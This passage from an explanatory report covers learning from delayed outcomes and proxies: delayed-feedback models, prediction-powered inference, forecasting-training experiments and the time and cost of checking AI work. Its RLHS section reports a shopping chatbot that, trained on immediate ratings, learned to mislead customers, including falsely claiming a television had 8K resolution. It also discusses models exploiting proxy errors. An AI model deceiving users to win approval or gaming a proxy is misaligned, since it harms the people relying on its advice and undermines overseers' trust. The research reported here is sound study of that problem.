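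Advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They want to predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy something, but the purchase may come weeks later. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of purchases came within a day of the click and the rest came over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Waiting 30 days for the true labels leaves the predictions out of date, but counting every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure biases them.

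Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed modelling the delay as well as the outcome. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the probability that a case ever succeeds and λ be 1 divided by the average delay. Each case then contributes one of two terms:

success seen after time d: p × λe^(−λd)

silence up to time a: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

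The silence term adds the probability that a case will never succeed to the probability that it will succeed later. A computer searches for the values of p and λ that make the whole record most likely, and both can vary with the features of each case. In the example, the probability of a year's silence is 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88, so a project still has a 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or about 20%, chance of success after a silent year. After five silent years, the chance is only 3%. Under this model, silence is weak evidence of failure at first and becomes strong evidence as it continues.

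If the average delay is already known, dividing 12% by 39% recovers the true 30% for projects of the same age. Fitting Chapelle's full model is slow, so Safari and colleagues developed a faster method on a similar principle. It fits a simple model that ignores the delay, then adjusts the result for the share of successes that should have appeared by now.

The delay is hard to learn from young cases. A success rate of 12% after one year fits a true rate of 30% with an average delay of two years as well as it fits a true rate of 53% with an average delay of four years. The timing of the early successes hardly helps to tell these apart. Among 1,000 projects with 118 successes in the first year, about 66 would fall in the first six months under the shorter delay and about 63 under the longer one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only older projects can show which is right, and for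 ten-year questions they would have to be very old.

The method also relies on assumptions that suit advertisements better than research. Safari and colleagues list several, including that the true success rate stays constant, that almost no successes come after a fixed cut-off, and that a success can never be undone. In research, a later experiment can overturn a result. The exponential curve is questionable even for purchases. A single exponential that put 58.7% of purchases on the first day would put 99.8% within a week, which does not fit the long tail in Criteo's data. Letting the average delay differ between cases helps, but perhaps not enough. The delays can also change over time, and *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that these corrections often assume the same pattern of delay in training and in use.

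### Stretching a few true answers with many proxy scores

A proxy can provide information before the true answer arrives. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) gives the example of an ebook shop that learns the outcome of a sale only after 90 days. After one day, the shop knows the furthest page the buyer has reached. Proxies are equally useful when true answers are expensive rather than late, as in protein design.

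*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of true answers with a large set of proxy scores. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how strongly a model's protein designs bind on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its proxy scores for 10,000 untested designs average 60. It also tests 100 designs chosen at random. Their proxy scores average 62, but their measured strengths average 50, so the proxy overestimates strength by about 12 points. Subtracting 12 from 60 gives an estimate of 48.

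The estimate is sound however bad the proxy is, because the tested designs reveal the proxy's average error. A good proxy makes the estimate more precise. A later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, called PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the proxy. With n true answers, N further proxy scores and the best weight, the combination is as precise as this many true answers:

n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))

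Here r is the correlation between proxy and truth, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if there is a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 laboratory tests (assays) combined with 10,000 proxy scores give an estimate about as precise as 273 assays alone would. At the lowest laboratory price given earlier, $119 per design, the extra 173 assays would cost about $20,600. The original method gives the proxy full weight, which would lower the equivalent to about 244 assays if proxy and truth vary equally widely.

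Even an unlimited supply of proxy scores would raise the total only to 278, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 assays. A better proxy helps more. The same data would be worth about 940 assays if the correlation were 0.95, but only 133 if it were 0.5.

All of this requires the tested cases to be a random sample of the cases in question. A laboratory can pick cases at random, but getting a random sample is much harder with late answers, because the first to arrive are usually not typical. In the research project example, every case that resolved within one year would be a success, so using only those cases to correct a proxy would make the estimate far too optimistic.

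### Optimising against the proxy

The gain can mostly disappear when a model starts to optimise its answers for the proxy score. Suppose proxy and truth both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, and a model keeps only the 1% of designs with the highest proxy scores. These designs have such similar scores that the remaining differences are a poor guide to which are better, and the correlation among them falls to about 0.38. For them, 100 assays combined with 10,000 proxy scores are about as informative as 117 assays alone.

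Selection also makes old corrections wrong. Some designs score highly because they are good and others because the proxy overestimates their quality, and choosing the highest scores favours both. The selected designs' proxy scores average 2.7 standard deviations above the original mean, but their true quality averages only 2.1 above it. A correction based on assays of the original designs would miss this gap. To measure it, the laboratory has to test a fresh random sample of the designs that the model now produces.

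Training can do more damage than selection, because it can lead a model to new kinds of answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes. The correlation could then fall to zero or become negative. If it is zero, the best weight for the proxy is also zero, and 100 assays are worth no more than they would be without it. Giving the proxy full weight would be worse than ignoring it, because it would add noise. Finding out how often the correlation falls this far when developers train language models takes experiments, since it can't be derived from a theorem about a fixed proxy.

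### Answers that are wrong or never arrive

The theorems assume that the answers treated as true are correct. In the protein study described earlier, the rate at which two laboratories disagreed suggested an error rate of about 6% per measurement. If 20% of designs really bind and the laboratory misjudges 6% of both the binders and the non-binders, it will report that 23.6% bind. With 100 assays, the standard error (the typical size of random error) is about 4.2 percentage points. Adding 10,000 proxy scores that have a correlation of 0.8 with the laboratory's results reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points. This makes the estimate look more trustworthy, but it is still 3.6 points too high.

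The theorems also depend on the answers arriving. Esposito and colleagues assume that every round's result arrives exactly once before the end. In Chapelle's model, every case eventually either succeeds or can safely be counted as a failure. Without a cut-off or some older cases for comparison, nobody can tell whether a missing answer is late or will never arrive.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied learning when answers arrive after ever-longer delays. In their example, forecasters predict a fair coin once before seeing it, a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. The best forecast is always 50%, but a gambler who is always certain of heads can appear to do better. By the end of the fifth coin, each forecaster has made 11,111 predictions, 10,000 of them about that coin. If it lands heads,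 the gambler's total squared error is at most 1,111, while the sensible forecaster's is about 2,778. The same thing can happen again with every new coin, so no forecaster can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero under these conditions.

If thousands of outstanding long-range forecasts all depend on whether there will be a recession, they provide little more evidence about a forecaster's skill than one forecast when they resolve. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore compare forecasters on widely spaced predictions whose results are independent. Their algorithm eventually matches a forecaster that gives the best possible predictions, if one is available to it, but they can prove only very weak limits on how long this takes. The guarantee also covers only predictions whose outcomes someone eventually sees, so it doesn't apply to safety claims that never resolve.

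## Experiments that train models on late outcomes or on early approval

Researchers have tested what language models learn from proxies and from true outcomes. Some experiments trained models on *immediate feedback*, meaning a judgement of an answer made before its consequences are known. Others used an *outcome-based reward*, a training signal computed from what happened. Most experiments with real outcomes involve forecasting, because the true answers eventually appear in the news.

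### A shopping adviser trained on ratings

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. Raters who judge advice before anyone acts on it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such ratings teaches a model to mislead people.

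The experiment used an artificial shop in which a chatbot advised customers on three products at a time, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a list of each product's features, some of them marked as unspecified, but customers could learn about the features only by asking. Each customer had one strict requirement, such as 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customers and rated the conversations. The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and learned from 10,000 comparisons.

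Liang and colleagues scored each customer's decision by its *true utility*:

- buying nothing scores 0;
- buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1;
- buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid.

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

When raters judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The Llama-2 chatbot finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since the lowest possible utility is −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, which was worse than buying nothing. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although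 its list did not specify that television's resolution.

The researchers then trained another copy in the same way, but showed the rater a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, before it gave its rating. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to +0.18. The same pattern appeared with a second training method, and when the chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses.

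### Why an inaccurate simulation can help

Liang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two estimates of how useful the advice will be. The *foresight value* is the utility the user expects after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the utility a separate simulator estimates without seeing the chatbot's replies.

Suppose the $1,010 television has a 20% chance of offering 8K resolution. Buying it scores 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot persuades the user that the chance is 90%, the foresight value is +0.8, and training rewards the false claim. A poor simulator might put the chance at 40%, which gives a hindsight value of −0.2. That value is also wrong, but it still counts against the recommendation, and the chatbot's claims can't raise it.

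This protection works only if the simulator is accurate enough to tell good decisions from bad ones. A simulator that estimated the chance at 60% would give the purchase a value of +0.2, and training would reward bad advice. In the shop, even a weak simulator was accurate enough. Utility still reached +0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one.

The simulation also has to cover enough future steps. In the mathematical model, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the simulation covers the present and the next N steps, it leaves out a share γ^(N+1) of the possible total value. Simulating 50 steps ahead leaves out 0.5% when γ is 0.9, but 60% when γ is 0.99.

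### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then tried two versions of the Llama-3 chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a requirement, asked questions, read answers that the chatbot had generated earlier, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

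| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

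The participants shopped for invented products with requirements that someone else had chosen, and they spent no money of their own. An AI produced the ratings used in training. In a separate check, that AI preferred the same chatbot as most of the human raters in all ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, an AI that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still match them in all ten about 6% of the time.

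Consequences were also easy to simulate in the shop, because a list of features settled most questions. Simulating the effects of career advice or a new tax would require a difficult forecast. The experiment is good evidence that training on early approval can teach a model to mislead, but much weaker evidence that simulation would prevent this when consequences are slow and complicated.

### Replaying events that have already resolved

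Researchers can train a model on real outcomes without waiting if the events have already happened and the model doesn't know about them. A language model's knowledge largely stops at its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ended. Researchers can ask about a later event, show the model only news from before that event, and score the forecast immediately. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about one such project, waiting for future events would delay any useful signal by at least weeks. For the accompanying paper, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated training questions automatically from daily news.

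Another 2025 project trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, as Han, Zhang and colleagues recount in *FutureWorld* (2026). Its lead author extended the approach the following year. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated yes-or-no questions from an archive of news frozen at a certain date. A separate language model with access to later news worked out what had happened. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, saw only the earlier news and made four forecasts per question. Each forecast earned a log score:

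reward = ln(p) if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it did not

Here p is the model's forecast probability. Training then strengthened the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above the average of the four. If the four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens, the rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11. Their average is −0.30, so training favours the forecasts of 80% and 90%. If the event hadn't happened, training would have favoured 60% and 70%. A single outcome can therefore push the model away from the best estimate. Over many questions these errors tend to cancel out, because forecasting the true probabilities gives the highest log score on average.

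The researchers trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and tested only on later ones. One test used 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives two measures of error for that test, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts. The *calibration error* is the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. For example, if a model gives a group of events a 90% probability and 70% of them happen, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

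| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, seven forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 automatically generated test questions. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that. Training helped more than combining several forecasts or using a model seven times as large.

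The experiment had no version trained on a rater's opinion of the forecasts, so it doesn't show that training on outcomes works better than training on early approval. Some of the gain may also come from learning how often such questions resolve "yes". *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic, 2026) shows how much that can matter. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 points and perfect foresight gets 100. On Metaculus questions from spring 2025, always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3. Training on about 10,000 replayed questions raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8.

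### Getting more from each outcome

In both experiments, the evidence was fixed before training began, so the model never learned how to search for it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search a dated archive itself. The model also forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, so 1,028 resolved events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than the earlier ones because many questions had more than two possible answers. Spreading the probability evenly among the possible answers would have scored 0.771 and 0.680.

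Training on several dates worked better than training on one. But forecasts of the same event share an outcome, so 3,965 tasks carry less information than 3,965 separate events would. The same problem arises, as described earlier, when thousands of forecasts all depend on one recession.

Details of the training method can also degrade the training signal. Mantic found that training was more stable with a reward based on the Brier score than with one based on the log score. This may be because a single Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while a log penalty can be very large. It could reach 6.9 under the limits that Turtel and colleagues placed on probabilities.

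Ye and colleagues identify a subtler problem with GRPO, a popular training algorithm. In its usual form, it measures how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. They prove that, with a large group, this division pushes the model towards a distorted probability for each outcome:

distorted probability ∝ true probability ÷ spread of rewards when that outcome occurs

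Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 80%. Under the Brier score, the rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by this spread gives the two outcomes relative weights of 0.8 and 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, so training pushes the model towards a forecast of 0.8 ÷ 0.85, or about 94%. All three teams left out the division by the spread.

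### Waiting for the real outcome

Han and colleagues trained models on questions about events that had not happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, their system, FutureWorld, selected 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day from roughly 2,000 candidates. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and it made four attempts at each question. The system stored every attempt, and at 8.30 p.m. the next day it looked up the outcomes, calculated rewards from the Brier score and used them to update the model.

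The researchers ran this process for eight days on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each original model and its eight daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so easier questions on later days could not explain any improvement. Accuracy generally rose over the eight versions, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The models also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. The experiment did not compare this process with replayed training, so it doesn't show which method models learn more from.

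Over five days, the system could not retrieve an outcome on time for an average of 35.65% of the questions. Some events were postponed or cancelled, and some sources published late. The system discards a question after one failed attempt, so at that rate it loses about 178 of the 500 questions each evening.

Discarding questions with missing outcomes can also bias the training. Suppose 30% of questions would eventually resolve "yes", and the system misses 20% of the "yes" outcomes and 42% of the "no" outcomes. It would lose about 35% of the questions, and 37% of those left would be "yes". A model trained on them would learn to give probabilities that are too high. Han and colleagues do not report whether "yes" and "no" outcomes were missing at different rates.

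### What replay and live training each get wrong

Replay removes the wait, but information about the future can leak into training or testing. The model may already know about an event, or the archive may contain a page updated later. Ye and colleagues reduced the first risk by using only events from after the model's public release. Training questions can also leak information. Mantic's ran until December 2025, months after the spring 2025 test questions, so some may have revealed facts that helped with the test. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on later forecasts.

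In live training, the outcome can't leak because it doesn't exist yet. But the models in FutureWorld could look up betting odds and other people's forecasts online. Han and colleagues did not block these sources, so some of the improvement may come from learning to consult them.

In live training, the model also changes before the outcomes of its forecasts arrive. In FutureWorld, the model makes each day's forecasts half an hour before it learns from the previous day's. After the first update, each batch of results is therefore for forecasts made by the version before the current one. A lag of one version probably does little harm, but if outcomes took a year and the model were updated daily, the results would be for forecasts made by a model 365 versions old.

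Developers can partly correct for this by giving each old attempt a weight:

weight = probability that the current model would produce the attempt ÷ probability that the old model had of producing it

These weights can become extreme for long answers. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the current model is 1% more likely to produce each one, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A few attempts could then outweigh all the others. Training algorithms usually limit the weights, which makes learning more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. Replay avoids the problem because the current model makes a new attempt and gets its reward immediately.

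A one-day wait also limits what the model can learn about. FutureWorld's questions included the next day's highest temperature in Dallas and the price of a breed of pig. A model can become good at these by finding the latest data and adjusting it slightly. It gets no practice judging how a new law will affect an industry over five years.

### Rewarding the reasoning before the outcome is known

Outcomes are noisy as well as late. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 50% to 70%, and the true probability is 70%. On average, this improves its Brier score by 0.04. But in any single case, the score improves by 0.16 if the event happens and gets worse by 0.24 if it doesn't. It would take about 80 independent outcomes to show reliably that the change was an improvement. A perfect judge could reward the change with 0.04 every time, without waiting for the outcome.

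Market prices are one early reward of this kind. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between market prices and outcomes as a trade-off between bias and random variation. Luck affects market prices less than outcomes, but a model trained to match prices also learns the market's mistakes. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a switch from market prices to real outcomes that came with much larger improvements. The project also adopted a richer training environment and a larger model, so the switch may not have caused the improvements.

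An AI judge can also mark the reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a *rubric*, a list of marking criteria, that covered the model's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. Without seeing the outcome, the judge gave each stage of the work a mark between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact. The researchers then tested the models on real events.

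| Version of Qwen3.6-35B | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With a system for keeping notes | 0.193 | Not tested |
| After learning from example forecasts | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric training (PPO algorithm) | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| After rubric training (GRPO algorithm) | 0.160 | 0.176 |

Market prices at the same deadline scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions. Most of the improvement on that test came before the rubric training, while most of the improvement on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, came from the rubric. Without the note-keeping system, rubric training with PPO worsened the Polymarket score to about 0.238.

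These results show that a reward based only on reasoning can improve real forecasts. They don't show that it works better than rewarding outcomes, because the main comparisons don't include a version of the model trained on outcomes. Chai and colleagues prove that a rubric can give the same average training signal as the final outcome with less noise, but only if each rubric mark equals the expected change in the final reward. Checking whether a real rubric comes close to meeting that condition still requires known outcomes.

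Chai and colleagues also examined 150 forecasting attempts by leading models on 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The researchers conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning quality. But these errors may make little difference to short-term forecasts, in which case penalising them would do little for accuracy. Thirty questions are too few to settle this.

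### Delayed effects in a simulated business

Forecasting shows whether a model can predict events, but not whether it can act well when its own decisions have delayed effects. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies this in a 90-day simulation of a fresh produce wholesaler. An AI agent decides each morning what to buy. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may order less for weeks.

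Of 16 leading models, only three made more profit on average than a fixed buying rule. A closer analysis covered nine models in 323 runs where customers reacted to short deliveries. The agents connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 21.4% of runs. They both made this connection and extended protection against shortages to all customers within three days in only 3.7% of runs.

In an early training attempt, Bansal and colleagues rewarded a model for restocking individual products well each day. Its daily scores rose, but its profit over the 90 days fell. The daily scores did not account for how products affect each other, for example by sharing delivery fees and limited cash.

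In the main experiment, the researchers rewarded the final result instead. They restored recorded runs to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model Qwen3.8-27B continue each four times. A continuation earned a reward if it ended with more profit than the recorded run. The researchers then compared the trained and untrained models over 12 simulated quarters in a business that neither had seen.

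The trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better per quarter. The change in behaviour was clearer. The untrained model withdrew its protection for customers 5.8 times per quarter, compared with once for the trained model. Rewarding a later result made the model more consistent, but the experiment was too small to show that it made the business more profitable.

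### Which delays the experiments cover

The table compares the delays in these experiments. Simulated delays test whether a model can learn from distant consequences, but they don't require anyone to wait.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Delay between answer and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Ratings after a simulated purchase | One simulated purchase |
| Turtel and colleagues | Real events, replayed | Days to several weeks |
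| Ye and colleagues | Real events, replayed | Varies, with forecast dates spread over seven months |
| Han and colleagues | Real events, live | One day |
| Bansal and colleagues | Profit in a simulated business | 5 to 30 simulated days |
| Chai and colleagues | An AI judge with a rubric | One day to about three weeks, in the tests |

None of these experiments trained a model on real outcomes that took years to arrive. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Chai and colleagues finished training in late August 2026 and counted only the questions that had resolved by September 16. Their results therefore cover only the questions that resolved soonest.

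The closest thing to a long-range test in this group is a check for logical consistency. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. *OpenForecaster* reports that training reduced such inconsistencies in forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15% overall on one measure, although inconsistencies between an event and its opposite rose by 46%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, since a model that gives Norway a 90% chance of joining the European Union and a 10% chance of staying out is consistent whether or not 90% is a reasonable estimate.

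Replay can't easily cover ten-year delays, because the events must come after the model's knowledge cutoff. In December 2026, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 can train on delays of at most about eleven months. Training on ten-year delays would require a model with no data from after 2016. Private records may avoid this limit, since public training data shouldn't contain them. Lightning Rod, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, has used outcomes from later in patients' records to train models to predict clinical events.

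Policy advice is harder to replay than news or medical records. An archive shows what happened after a government chose a policy, but not what would have happened if the government had followed the model's advice instead.

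## Measured time and money spent checking AI work

The training experiments scored answers automatically or with an AI judge. In ordinary use, a person often has to read an AI's work before anyone relies on it. A few studies have timed this reading, and others have measured what automated checks cost.

### Professional work

For the GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues collected work from 44 occupations. One task, for example, asks an accountant for the profit-and-loss report of a music tour. On the 220 public tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do the work by hand, which is worth $361 at median wages. The average review, 109 minutes as noted earlier, was worth $86. Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate what GPT-5 would save an expert:

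| How the expert uses GPT-5 | Speed compared with working by hand | Cost compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the output without review | 90 times as fast | 474 times as cheap |
| Reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it fails | 1.12 times as fast | 1.18 times as cheap |
| Reviews repeated attempts until one succeeds | 1.39 times as fast | 1.63 times as cheap |

The estimates that include review follow the break-even rule given earlier, and they depend heavily on what counts as a failure. An attempt counted as a success only if graders preferred it to a human expert's work, which happened 39% of the time. The expert redid every other task from scratch.

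Lijo recalculated the result without the second assumption. If failed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5 would make the expert 3.6 times as fast, so the true speedup for this way of working is between 1.12 and 3.6 times. A better model could not exceed 3.6 by much, because review alone takes 27% as long as doing the task.

A second review of GPT-5's failures suggests a figure near the middle of that range. Other experts rated about 29% of the failures as bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. If only the bad and catastrophic failures needed redoing, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as working by hand.

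The times are uncertain. Monitoring software timed the reviews, but the experts who wrote the tasks reported from memory how long they took to do. Elsewhere in the same paper, the average for the 220 tasks is 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, with no explanation for the difference. Using that figure would raise the estimate for a single attempt from 1.12 to about 1.24. The reviewers also ranked two or more pieces of work and wrote justifications, which may take longer than deciding whether one piece is fit to use. Even with this effort, two experts agreed on which piece was better only 71% of the time.

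A later study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), compared recorded times for experts using AI with times for experts working alone on the same 220 tasks. The experts using AI took about 23% less time. Their times included prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, but the study doesn't separate reviewing from the rest. Their work also seems to have been better. The AI model GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted ones. An AI judge made these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases.

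Newer versions of the benchmark focus on quality. GDPval-AA v2, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rates models on a scale where human experts score about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The rating doesn't measure how long a person needs to check the work.

Checking may also take longer in a real office than it does for GDPval graders, because a reviewer may have to reconstruct what the client wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each GDPval prompt contains the full context of the task, which workers normally have to find out for themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about three such benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and conclude that high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs.

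### Software development

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers on 246 tasks from their own projects, which they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR also labelled screen recordings of the work. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, this is nearly 11 minutes, so reviewing was a substantial part of the extra work but not all of it. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting.

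The developers thought AI had made them faster, but they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. This is a reason to be cautious about GDPval's self-reported times.

Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. The 19% figure is an average of proportional changes, so a short task counts as much as a long one. Across all tasks, the developers spent 24% more hours in total when they could use AI. Both figures are imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. METR's range for the 19% figure is 2% to 39% slower, and a method that Lijo considers safer for small samples gives a range from 0.2% faster to 42% slower. The data also can't show how often AI helped, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. It could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

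The trial recorded one sign of errors that the developers had missed, which was the time they spent on fixes after a project's reviewers had commented. This averaged 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In METR's late-2025 follow-up, by contrast, developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, or 25% fewer hours in total. However, only nine returned, and METR warned of a selection problem because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the follow-up understates the benefit. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and therefore should not be taken as an estimate for current ones.

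### Automated checkers

A second AI model can check an answer much faster than a person, but the check may cost many times as much as the answer. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common methods. In some, a model criticises and revises an answer. In others, models answer the same question repeatedly and take a vote, debate each other, or submit their answers to an AI judge.

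In the worst cases, adding one such check to one output multiplied the time by 28.9 on an instruction-following task and the cost by 53.2 on a coding task. The answers came from a model with only 8 billion parameters, while one of the checks used a model with 70 billion, so the ratios partly reflect how little time and money the answers took. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, and some checks made the answers worse.

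Many of the checks on instructions, code and mathematics left more than 60% of the answers unchanged. Ro and colleagues therefore let the next steps of a job begin while the check is still running. If the check changes the answer, the system discards the later work and starts again from the corrected answer. The expected waste is

expected waste = (1 − share of answers left unchanged) × cost of the later work

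Starting the later work before the check finishes saves time but spends slightly more on computing, because the work is wasted if the check changes the answer. If the check leaves 80% of answers unchanged and the later work costs $1, the expected waste is 20 cents. On a coding benchmark, this method cut the average time to a fully checked result by 48.7%. It works only when the system can undo the later steps, so it would not suit a step like giving a patient a drug.

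In one part of Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, described earlier, a small Claude model wrote 20 drafts without planted errors, and a larger one checked every figure and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The small model made no mistakes in any of the 140 briefs it wrote for the study, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate on such briefs was below about 2.1%. That limit is known only because Lijo compared all 140 briefs with the correct figures.

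Lijo also planted one wrong figure in each draft and limited how many lines of the company accounts a reviewer could look up. Reviewers caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure. A reviewer can thus pick out the most suspicious figure fairly well, but each lookup after the first adds only about 8 or 9 percentage points.

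### Cheap flags and expensive follow-up

An automated check that costs almost nothing can still create a lot of human work. Language models sometimes invent references, and scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well AI models detect invented references. They estimate that checking 1,000 references with a model costs $0.17 to $5.00, or $3.42 to $13.25 if the model can also search databases. Without search, the typical wait for a single question was 1 to 19 seconds.

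A model's flag is an accusation against an author, so a person has to check each flag. The table applies the measured error rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are fake, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic. The assumed checking time is five minutes per flag.

| Model | Cost of the AI check | Fakes caught, out of 20 | Real references flagged | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least $3.30 | About 10 | 49 | 5 hours |
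| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 18 | 151 | 14 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 17 | 403 | 35 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.25 | 18 | 688 | 59 hours |

Choosing DeepSeek-V3.2 over Claude Opus 4.7 would save $4.75 in computing but add about 45 hours of human work. Even with the two better models, only one in every six to ten flagged items is fake. Rewording the instructions alone changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the error rates depend on the instructions as well as the model.

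Access to databases didn't solve the problem. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. In a separate test with three databases, Kim and colleagues found that this rule flagged 73% of the real references. Flagging only references missing from all three reduced false alarms to 5%, but the share of fakes caught fell from 84% to 25%, because many fakes are real papers with altered details.

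The best results came from running a rule-based program first and sending only its undecided cases to an AI model. That combination caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real references. In the example, this would mean about 56 flags and under five hours of human time. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

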